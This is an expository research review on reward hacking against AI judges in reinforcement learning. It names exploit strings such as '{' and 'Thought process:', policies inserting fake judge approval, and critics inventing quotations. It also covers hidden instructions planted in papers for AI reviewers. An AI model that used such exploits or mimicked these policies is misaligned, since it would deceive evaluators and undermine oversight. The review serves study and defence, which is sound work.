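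In the available comparisons, model size had little effect on exploitation. Gao and colleagues tried policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of undeserved credit grew by about 25 percentage points, as it had with 7 billion. Neither group tested models as large as the leading ones. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks after seeing policies exploit them in large runs, which is some evidence that the problem persists in larger models.

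The other weakness is that true quality is usually measured by another model, so a rising score can mean that the policy has improved or that it has fooled both judges. Liu and colleagues had to read the responses to tell which had happened.

In some experiments, researchers avoid this problem by planting the error themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment that adds a known bias to a judge, so that researchers can see when a policy begins to exploit it. However, the planted error is artificial, and real judges may have subtler ones.

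Planting an error in a judge also lets researchers see when a policy misses an exploit. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted any answer the policy had not put in a box, right or wrong. In one run, a policy was exploiting this error by step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 answers it should have rejected. But a policy that the researchers had not primed with unboxed answers wrote only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge.

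## Which exploit does training find first?

The first exploit training finds is usually the one that earns the most reward at the start, which needn't be the one the judge accepts most readily. In the main experiments of Lyu and colleagues, from November 2026, policies exploited their judges in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern that came first was the one with the highest exposure, defined as how often the policy produced a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest false positive rate came first in only six.

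The experiments address a puzzling result from Huang and colleagues, who trained a policy with 7 billion parameters on mathematics against two related judges. The policy never exploited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, even though that judge accepted many meaningless responses in tests. It did exploit R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same model after extra training that made it more accurate. After about 450 steps against this second judge, the policy began to answer with a single "{" or a long string of random characters. Its reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers eventually became much less favorable. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policy was too weak to exploit the less accurate judge.

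### Rewards per step

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses at each training step. If it produces one pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts that pattern 60% of the time, the pattern earns

256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1

rewards per step. A pattern that the policy produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns only 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 2.3. An audit of the judge alone would point to the pattern with the 90% rate, but the other one collects rewards a third faster.

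Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. For a pattern that makes up a share *p* of responses, the equation reduces to

change in *p* = *p*(*w* − 1),

where *w* is the average factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of those responses. If the policy never produces the pattern, *p* is zero and there is nothing to multiply. If the judge never accepts it, training gives *w* no reason to exceed 1.

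### Planting the patterns

Lyu and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 kinds of meaningless response, 13 from Huang and colleagues' tests plus the opener "Thought process:". The policy wrote one of these unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses.

The team therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, with some replaced by meaningless strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three starting policies so that every pattern had each share once. This kept a pattern's frequency independent of how often the judges accepted it.

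Earlier work had shown that even a small share of cheating examples in the training data can matter. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models number puzzles that they could pass by solving them or by tampering with the code that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The team then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. After further reinforcement learning, one of the six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96% of puzzles. It disabled the check, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the puzzle's target number.

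Lyu and colleagues sampled each starting policy to see how often it produced each pattern, and recorded every exposure before training. Their 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each:

- 24 runs combined four judges, three starting policies, and hard or easy problems.
- Nine runs tested three further judges on hard problems.
- Three control runs used a policy with no planted patterns.

The judge's verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker supplied the hidden labels by comparing each final answer with the correct one, and its labels matched a blind manual check on 195 of 200 responses. For each pattern, the team measured the share of responses that used it and passed the judge despite being wrong. They counted the pattern as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

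### What the seven judges accepted

In the audit, each judge graded the same string for each pattern on 471 problems, except that the random characters changed each time. The table gives some of the acceptance rates and each judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers, half of which were correct.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Meaningless responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9% | "{" 63%; "Thought process:" 61% |
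| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | "{" 13%; "Thought process:" 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 96.7% | claim that theorems prove the answer 90%; claim to have used "advanced algorithms" 61%; fake system notice 30% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 98.5% | no string above 0.4% |
| General-Verifier | 98.8% | unsupported explanations 28.5% (average over several wordings, from Huang and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.7% | "Thought process:" 86%; "{" 69% |
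| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | not measured | "{" 84.7%; "Thought process:" 3.2%; fake system notice 0.6% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers predicted these rates poorly, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests. xVerify and Qwen2.5-7B differ in accuracy by only 0.2 points. The team also audited Qwen3.8-27B but didn't train against it, because every pattern would have earned less than 0.17 rewards per step.

The audit may explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Their tests averaged over several symbols, which made the two judges look similar, with acceptance rates of 23.6% and 29.5%. But the policy had used "{", which the exploited judge accepted about five times as often as the other did. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies on hard problems against both judges, the policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. Huang and colleagues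 used a larger policy without planted patterns, so the explanation fits their result but remains unproven.

### The first pattern to take hold

In all 12 runs with exploitation, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but it was the pattern the policy produced most often in only two. In five of the runs, the first pattern exploited did not rank highest on either of the two measures that exposure combines.

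This result partly follows from the definition. Exposure is the number of rewards a pattern is expected to earn in the first step, and training reinforces whatever earns reward, so the pattern with the highest exposure should lead early on. The experiments also show that this lead usually lasts long enough to determine which pattern takes hold first. However, the 12 runs are not fully independent, because they began from only three starting policies.

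The judge's false positive rate is good at separating patterns that policies exploit from those they don't. When one exploited and one unexploited pattern are drawn at random from the 24 runs with the four main judges, the false positive rate ranks the exploited one higher 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Auditing the judge alone is therefore a good way to find dangerous patterns, but a poor way to predict which one policies will exploit first.

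Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation begins. The winning patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then, and the starting step *t* approximately followed

ln *t* = 5.64 − 1.03 ln *x*,

where *x* is the number of rewards per step at the start. For the invented patterns above, this gives about step 89 for the one that earns 3.1 and step 119 for the one that earns 2.3, if neither gets in the other's way.

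Six further runs tested the product more directly, each with two planted patterns that together made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The pattern with the higher exposure won all six, each time within the range of steps that the team had predicted but earlier than the central estimate. With Qwen2.5-Math as the judge, the claim to have used advanced algorithms beat the claim about theorems. The judge accepts the theorem claim more often, but the policy produced the algorithm claim at least 3.6 times as often. In another pairing, the theorem claim beat the fake system notice, even though the policy produced the notice more often. Each of the six runs had its own starting policy, so they are better evidence than six more runs from the original three policies would have been.

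The separate test of dose was less conclusive. Policies exploited 7 of 112 patterns planted at 4.0%, 2 of 112 at 1.2%, and none at 0.3%, a trend that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Results from Khalifa and colleagues give the trend some support. With the number of examples fixed at 2,000, their models began to cheat later when 5% of the examples contained cheating than when 10% or 20% did.

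### Why policies exploited judges only on hard problems

Problems counted as hard if the original policy had solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved them five to seven times. Among the runs with planted patterns, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones.

GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, and the result is the response's advantage. Suppose the judge rewards a share *q* of a group of eight with 1 and the rest with 0. The average is *q*, and the squared deviations from it add up to 8*q*(1 − *q*). The sample variance divides this sum by seven, so a rewarded response has the advantage

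(1 − *q*) / √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7) = √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

*SPPO* (2026) gives the corresponding derivation for groups of any size. If the judge accepts only one response in a group of eight, *q* is 1/8 and that response has an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each accepted response has an advantage of 0.54. So an accepted "{" pushes the policy over four times as hard when it is the only accepted response in its group as when it is one of six.

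The actual difference was smaller. Early in training, the three judges that proved exploitable accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones, so the advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

That difference alone probably can't explain why no policy exploited a judge on easy problems. Some patterns on those problems had exposures as high as 9.4. By the timing formula, a pattern with that exposure would take over at about step 28 on hard problems. Even if it took 2.6 times as long on easy ones, it would take over well before step 300.

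Rejections supply the missing part. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability *f*, then averaging the gains from acceptance and the losses from rejection gives an expected advantage of

√(7/8) × (*f* − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

The expected advantage is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than the policy's average response. With *f* at 60%, it is 0.94 when *q* is 20% but −0.10 when *q* is 65%. On easy problems, a policy would lose reward by replacing its usual answers with such a pattern. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the expected advantage by how often the policy produced each pattern, and the product separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did (99.3% against 97.4%).

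Removing the division by the standard deviation would reduce the effect of difficulty but not eliminate it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this division gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts, and that the variant Dr. GRPO removes the extra weight. Lyu and colleagues calculate that under Dr. GRPO an accepted exploit would still have about twice the advantage on hard problems, but they didn't train with this variant. Their hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of two datasets, so difficulty wasn't the only difference.

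Training can find an exploit quickly even when the task is easy. The AI company Prime Intellect trained a model with 1 billion parameters on short writing tasks, with a secret bonus for using the word "silver" (*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, 2026). The word appeared in half of the responses by step 38 when the task was nearly impossible, and by step 47 when the model already had full marks for the task, but this took 58 to 77 steps when the model could still improve gradually. The model probably learned the exploit quickly on the easy task because Prime Intellect added the bonus to the task reward, so even a perfect response could gain from it. When a judge only accepts or rejects, an exploit can't earn more than a correct answer.

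### Takeovers and blocked patterns

A policy may switch to another exploit during training. In two runs with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the policy began to exploit "{" at step 40. It began to exploit "Thought process:" at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and by step 300 this phrase had replaced "{" in both. In six runs altogether, the policy began to exploit a new pattern later in training, and each time the judge accepted the new pattern more often than the first.

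The expected advantage explains why. Once nearly every output in a group is "{", the group's average acceptance rate approaches the 69% rate for "{", so writing "{" no longer brings any advantage. "Thought process:" is accepted 86% of the time, so it still has an expected advantage of about 0.34. But training can only switch to the pattern with the higher acceptance rate if the policy still produces it occasionally. In one run the policy had stopped producing it, and the first exploit remained.

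So a judge's false positive rates matter more later in training than at the start. Someone planning a long run should worry about the pattern the judge accepts most readily, even if it rarely appears at first.

Blocking one pattern can also lead training to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the pattern that had originally taken hold did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that had originally taken hold, and a different one took hold only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 in the other.

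Exposure predicted which exploit won in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the fake system notice had the higher exposure, but the claim about advanced algorithms won. Qwen2.5-Math accepts the notice 30% of the time, but the judge was already accepting 26% of the policy's responses, so the notice had almost no advantage. All four runs reused earlier starting policies and judges, so they show how succession can happen but not how often.

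### Patterns that accompany good answers

In open-ended writing, a pattern can spread before the policy exploits it, because it tends to appear in good responses. Wang and colleagues tested this with their planted judge biases. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks, and gave a bonus for one feature in each run, such as certain words or self-praise. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, generally sooner when the feature had accompanied good responses early in training. For example, the policy began exploiting a bonus for particular words at step 116 on the instruction-following tasks, where those words were slightly more common in good responses, but not until step 460 on the medical questions, where they were more common in bad ones.

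In two of the eight runs, the policy never exploited the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect the favoured feature was too rare, which would fit the exposure account, but they didn't test this by planting the feature at different rates.

Soubki and colleagues show that a pattern can spread this way without any bonus. They rewarded a small model only for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. When at least half of the hints were right, the model eventually followed almost every wrong hint as well. Training reinforced following the hint because doing so had coincided with correct answers often enough. A pattern can therefore soon become more common than its initial frequency suggests.

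### Rare and unlisted patterns

Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns themselves, which is the main limitation of their experiments. In the main runs, meaningless strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary training data is likely to contain. The three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. All the results come from a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy working on mathematics.

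The controls don't show that rare patterns are harmless. At the original policy's frequencies, all 14 patterns together would earn less than 0.03 rewards per step, even if the judge accepted every one. If the timing formula held that far outside the range it was fitted to, exploitation would take more than 10,000 steps, but DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero run lasted 10,400. Huang and colleagues' larger policy found "{" in about 450 steps without any planting.

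Prime Intellect's experiments also suggest that rarity only delays exploitation. In one, stories about an ancient forest earned a secret bonus for including the word "Tuesday". The word appeared in 0.16% of stories at first and in 47.7% by step 100. The bonus was completely reliable and the learning rate was 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues, so the step counts aren't comparable with theirs.

Measuring such rare patterns in advance is difficult. To estimate how often a model would cheat on coding problems, the research group EleutherAI started the model's reasoning with text that led towards cheating, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the earliest stage, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low, because most of the early cheating followed ordinary reasoning that never mentioned an exploit, so the method missed it. The trend in the estimates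 did predict which kinds of cheating would become common, but the test mostly compared a model fine-tuned to cheat with models that weren't, which is much easier than predicting the course of reinforcement learning.

An exposure audit also covers only the patterns on its list. Refusals that cited an invented policy fooled gpt-oss-120b, and nobody would have thought to list that pattern. A larger policy model can produce many more unlisted patterns.

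## Which defences hold when the model keeps optimising?

The most promising defence so far is to train a critic alongside the policy, but the critic learned to fool the judge too, and the defence worked only under a strict word limit. Many other defences have passed tests on a fixed list of exploits. Those tests are much easier than facing a policy in training or an author with a chatbot, because either can drop an exploit that stops working and look for another. Rubrics and stricter prompts didn't stop policies that could switch exploits in this way. With reasoning judges, one policy found a more elaborate exploit. When researchers blocked a single pattern, another took hold within 20 steps.

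### Teaching a judge to reject empty responses

Zhao and colleagues tried to fix the weakness they had found by adding examples of it to a judge's training data. They took 20,000 questions from the 160,000 graded examples behind Multi-sub RM and had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually introduces a plan without solving any of the problem, and labelled it NO. They checked that none of their ten test strings was among these sentences. Then they trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined 180,000 examples.

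The table shows the percentage of empty responses that these hardened judges and two earlier judges accepted. The hardened judges rejected almost all of them, and nearly all the exceptions are on NaturalReasoning, the test set closest to ordinary prose.

| Judge | NaturalReasoning, average of ten strings | NaturalReasoning, worst string | Other four test sets, worst string | Agreement with human graders (kappa) |
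|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no special training | 15.2 | 23.2 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 5.2 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Hardened 7B | 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.90 |
| Hardened 32B | 3.6 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.87 |

A judge could get low acceptance rates by rejecting everything, but the last column rules this out. It gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a judge agrees with human graders beyond what chance would produce. Five of the researchers graded 500 ordinary answers, and their majority verdict was used for the comparison. If half of the answers are right and the judge accepts half, a kappa of 0.90 means that the judge agrees with the majority on 95% of them.

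Most of the protection was there before the 20,000 failures were added to the training data. Multi-sub RM, trained without them, accepted 1.1% of the empty responses across all five test sets, while a model of the same size trained with them accepted 0.1%. The larger hardened judge did worse than Multi-sub RM on some strings. On NaturalReasoning, it accepted a full stop 5.0% of the time and "Respuesta" 5.4%, compared with 1.2% and 0.2% for Multi-sub RM. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a 32-billion-parameter model on the original examples alone, so the cause could be the judge's size rather than the added failures.

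Both hardened judges always rejected "Let's solve this problem step by step." It is the only complete sentence among the ten strings, so it most resembles the failures added to the training data. On NaturalReasoning, the larger judge accepted each of the other nine strings at least 1.3% of the time. Training seems to have protected the larger judge best against responses like those it was trained on.

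The remaining errors on these strings probably wouldn't matter in training, because training would favour a string with a 2.9% acceptance rate only if the policy's ordinary answers were accepted even less often.

Strings that nobody listed are the bigger worry. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to their English strings, and found several that work. "Let's do this step by step." fooled GPT-4o on 50.0% of GSM8K problems. But they tried the new strings only on GPT-4o, and report no training run against the hardened judges. Strings similar to known ones would be an easy test anyway, because a policy can move to something that looks nothing like them, as did the policy that refused requests under an invented rule.

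### Screening a document for hidden text

Hidden instructions allow a sturdier defence, because they must be invisible to people but readable by software. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, propose software that divides a paper into blocks and reads each block twice, once by extracting the text stored in the file and once by recognising the letters in an image of the page. A large difference between the two versions suggests that the file contains words no reader can see. A small classifier then estimates whether the suspicious text is an instruction.

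An earlier tool, PhantomLint, works similarly. According to Gharami and colleagues' summary, its developers ran it on more than 3,000 documents, including every ICML 2025 paper, and it detected many ways of hiding text with very few false alarms. However, reading text from page images takes a lot of computation and is sometimes inaccurate.

An author can't get past the comparison by rewording the instruction, because the comparison doesn't depend on what the hidden words mean. The author would have to exploit mistakes in the software that reads the page. A journal could even give the AI reviewer only the text recognised from the image, which would keep hidden words from reaching it but garble some equations.

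Screening for instructions is much weaker on its own, since an author can rephrase a command until the classifier lets it through. Zhou and colleagues, who hid instructions in ICLR submissions, built a detector that made the attacks succeed less often, but authors who adapted to it still got past it. Gharami and colleagues describe a broader test in which Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each of 12 published defences against manipulative prompts. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Some of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, so a test with fixed attacks can greatly understate how often adaptive ones succeed.

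Neither check catches visible rewording. In the reworded surgeon paragraph, the stored text and the printed text are identical, so the comparison finds nothing. The classifier has nothing to flag because "We offer a novel argument" is a claim about the paper, not an instruction to the reviewer. Flagging such sentences would mean flagging a large share of honest papers.

Gharami and colleagues add a third check, which makes small changes to the input and measures how much the model's output varies. The idea comes from a detector called JailGuard, whose accuracy on text was about 86% at best. If 10 of 10,000 submissions contained a hidden instruction, a check with that accuracy on both honest and manipulated papers would catch about nine of the 10 and wrongly flag about 1,400 honest papers.

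Paraphrasing a paper before review might still be worth testing as a defence against visible rewording. If an author has kept the best of 20 versions of an abstract, a fresh paraphrase should remove some of the advantage. But it would keep a claim of novelty or a new list of contributions, and such edits were common in Yang and colleagues' successful revisions.

### Training a critic alongside the policy

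In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a defence that they had tested against a policy free to search throughout training. It builds on a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei to train models by having them debate in front of a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used competition-style mathematics problems (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward). One debate goes like this:

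1. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, writes a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, writes a critique of the solution.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer is right. It doesn't see the correct answer, and training never changes it.
4. The solution earns the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critique earns the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solution, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.

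Training improves the model in both roles. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker model was then supervising a stronger one. The team kept the correct answers hidden and used them only for measurement, except in one comparison run, where they served as the policy's reward. In another comparison run, the team trained a policy with the judge but no critic.

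Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less informative. To measure this, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and TN count the judge's correct acceptances and rejections, and FP and FN its incorrect ones. A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth gets 0. Simple accuracy would be misleading here. If 73% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly everything is right about 73% of the time, but its coefficient is close to zero.

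The policy had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them at 60%. It also took unjustified shortcuts, wrote in a very authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a pile during the day, in order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters could be typed. The correct answer is 704. Letter 9 may already be done, or may arrive at any point in the afternoon, so if *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all the possible sets gives the total. The policy's answer was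 2⁷ = 128, because it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. After its argument, it wrote a long run of made-up approval from the critic and the judge, and the real judge marked 128 correct.

Liu and colleagues' much smaller policies had also learned to put a favourable assessment inside their own responses. Two teams saw the same trick with different models and tasks, which suggests that it arises easily in training and that a more capable policy doesn't avoid it.

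### How much the critic helped

With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.63% without the critic, 74.74% with it, and 77.30% when the correct answers supplied the reward. The critic therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the accuracy that the policy lost by learning from a fallible judge.

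The 45% is uncertain because it rests on few runs. The figure for correct answers comes from a single training run, and if it were one point higher or lower, the share recovered would be 37% or 57%. The figures for the judge come from three runs without the critic and four with it. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

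The levelling off matters more than the two points. A developer needs hidden labels to know where the peak is and stop there. Without them, a method that reaches 74% and stays there is much more useful than one that reaches 73% and then declines unnoticed.

However, some of the stability could come from exploits being delayed rather than prevented. To keep the two roles balanced, the team cut the learning rate by three quarters and used only half of each batch to train the solutions, so the policy had less opportunity to find exploits in the same number of steps. Delay can't easily explain the higher peak, but showing that accuracy never falls would require a longer run.

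Whether the critic keeps learning seems to matter. In preliminary experiments, training with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. Unlike a fixed list of known exploits, a critic that trains with the policy can respond when the policy's solutions change.

The team also tried two simpler remedies. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than the ordinary one, even though Raina and colleagues had found that an added phrase affected comparisons much less than scores. Comparisons trained the policy more efficiently towards solutions the judge preferred, which weren't always correct. The other remedy was to make the policy write short numbered steps, but performance peaked lower and declined faster.

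Another result suggests why patching individual exploits is hard. The policy that learned from correct answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones, while the policies that learned from the judge earned similar rewards on both. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes the same errors on all sorts of questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, an exploit that works on a few training prompts could soon appear in answers to many other prompts.

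### The critic's own exploits

The same judge rewarded the critic, which also found exploits. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy then collapsed. The critic used bold type and capitals, and insisted that the judge must reject the solution for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

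The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. Accuracy held up about equally well under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will lead to exploitation unless developers restrict the players. But a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

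Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. Its usual prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received no reward for confirming them, and by late training it rarely did so. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

The bluffing was worse when the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the policy reply made the judge more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The policy's replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

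Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty matters little, because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the model's solutions. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Their argument has some merit. Suppose the judge, after reading the critique, accepts a correct solution with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. Being correct then adds *a* − *b* to the policy's expected reward. If the critic's bluffs lower *a* from 0.9 to 0.6 and *b* from 0.5 to 0.2, the judge rejects 40% of correct solutions instead of 10%, but the added reward is still 0.4. The training signal disappears only when *a* equals *b*, as happens if the critic wins every debate.

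This may help explain why a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues at first seems to contradict the DeepMind result. According to Kenton and colleagues, that study used a similar design, and its solutions became more accurate even as the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to their harder problems and more capable models. The policy in the Wells study could already solve most of its problems, so the researchers had to handicap it by shortening its reasoning. The word limit may matter at least as much, given how quickly the DeepMind critic came to dominate without one. Both studies found that a critic trained to win will mislead the judge if it can.

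A critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on code and logic problems without training the debaters. Debate improved the judge's verdicts only when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and further replies made no difference. Elasky and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to subjects with less clear-cut answers.

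A defence also can't rely only on the critic being able to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it directly for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. In the ordinary debates, it was easier for the critic to learn to attack every solution, right or wrong.

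### What it takes to check a defence

To test a defence against hidden text, researchers can plant instructions in clean files and count how many the software finds. They know which files they altered, so nobody has to label them, and the test works as well for a philosophy paper as for one on machine learning. Researchers can test a judge just as easily by giving it a list of empty responses.

Defending against a policy that is still optimising requires hidden labels for new responses. Researchers could test the hardened judges this way fairly easily by training a policy against them on problems with numerical answers, checking the answers with a simple program, and examining every response that a judge accepts but the program rejects. They could then add each new exploit to the next round of the judges' training data, although the policy might go on finding others.

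Debate depends on hidden labels even more, because when a critic wins nearly every debate, the judge's verdicts look the same whether it is finding real errors or bluffing. The DeepMind team could tell that critiques needed a limit because they saw accuracy collapse.

For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest relying instead on a stronger judge that is kept out of training. Liu and colleagues tried something close to this, but the refusals fooled both their strong judge and GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. A stand-in judge is useful only if its errors differ from those of the judge used in training, and checking this requires some labels from another source.

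Human readers could grade the responses, but they would have to grade many of them. By the usual formula for comparing two independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% acceptable responses to 70% requires about 1,250 graded responses at each of two points in training. A program can check that many mathematics answers in seconds. Checking philosophical essays at two points in one training run would take about 2,500 expert readings, and the experts would often disagree about which essays were acceptable.

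## What do model judges of argument quality reward?

When people clearly prefer one argument to another, model judges usually prefer it too. Whether they respond to the reasoning is much less certain. Extra length and tidy formatting can reverse their verdicts. In the experiment closest to philosophy, a model trained on its own verdicts about moral arguments learned to sound decisive without getting better at moral judgment.

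### Agreement with experts and crowds

Philosophers rarely settle whether a theory such as utilitarianism is true, but they can often agree that an objection to it is good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses such agreement to test judges without an answer key. It contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, philosophy of mind and decision theory. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 for qualities such as strength, correctness, clarity and how central the point it targeted was to the position.

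Several raters graded the same 52 critiques and then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was although they held opposite views about its conclusion. So experts can sometimes estimate *V* for a philosophical argument without settling the question it addresses. But most of these raters were co-authors of the dataset, and a wider group of philosophers might agree less.

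The best model judge, GPT-5, came close to the experts. On 209 critiques that two experts rated, the second expert's ratings differed from the first's by a weighted average of 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Newer models may have closed this gap. However, Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could do well on their dataset by recognising style, because the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak.

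One of Claude Opus 4's largest mistakes shows how a familiar-sounding objection can mislead a judge. The text under attack claims to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

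Other studies compare model judges with crowdworkers. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) gave 12 open models 13,952 pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics. The models had to judge which argument was better in logic, in rhetoric (how well it persuades) and in dialectic (how well it helps to resolve the disagreement), or mark a tie. The best model, Llama-70B, gave the crowdworkers' answer 53% of the time. Always choosing the first argument would have matched 46% to 48% of the crowdworkers' answers.

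Ocampo and colleagues describe this agreement as moderate, with a kappa of 0.49. But they also report a kappa of 0.41 to 0.44 for always choosing the first argument, and the standard formula gives any constant answer a kappa of zero. If Llama-70B used the three answers about as often as the crowdworkers did, its standard kappa would be only about 0.2. The rankings built from its verdicts look better. They correlate at 0.48 with the human rankings, compared with 0.12 for the constant answer. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

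Results were more encouraging for longer texts. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. Some models agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The strongest judges ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to computer-generated speeches.

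The five judges that Sternlicht and colleagues selected for a further test all rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches. Since refusals have earned top marks for creative writing, high scores from several model judges are weak evidence of quality on their own.

### Can they tell good reasoning from good presentation?

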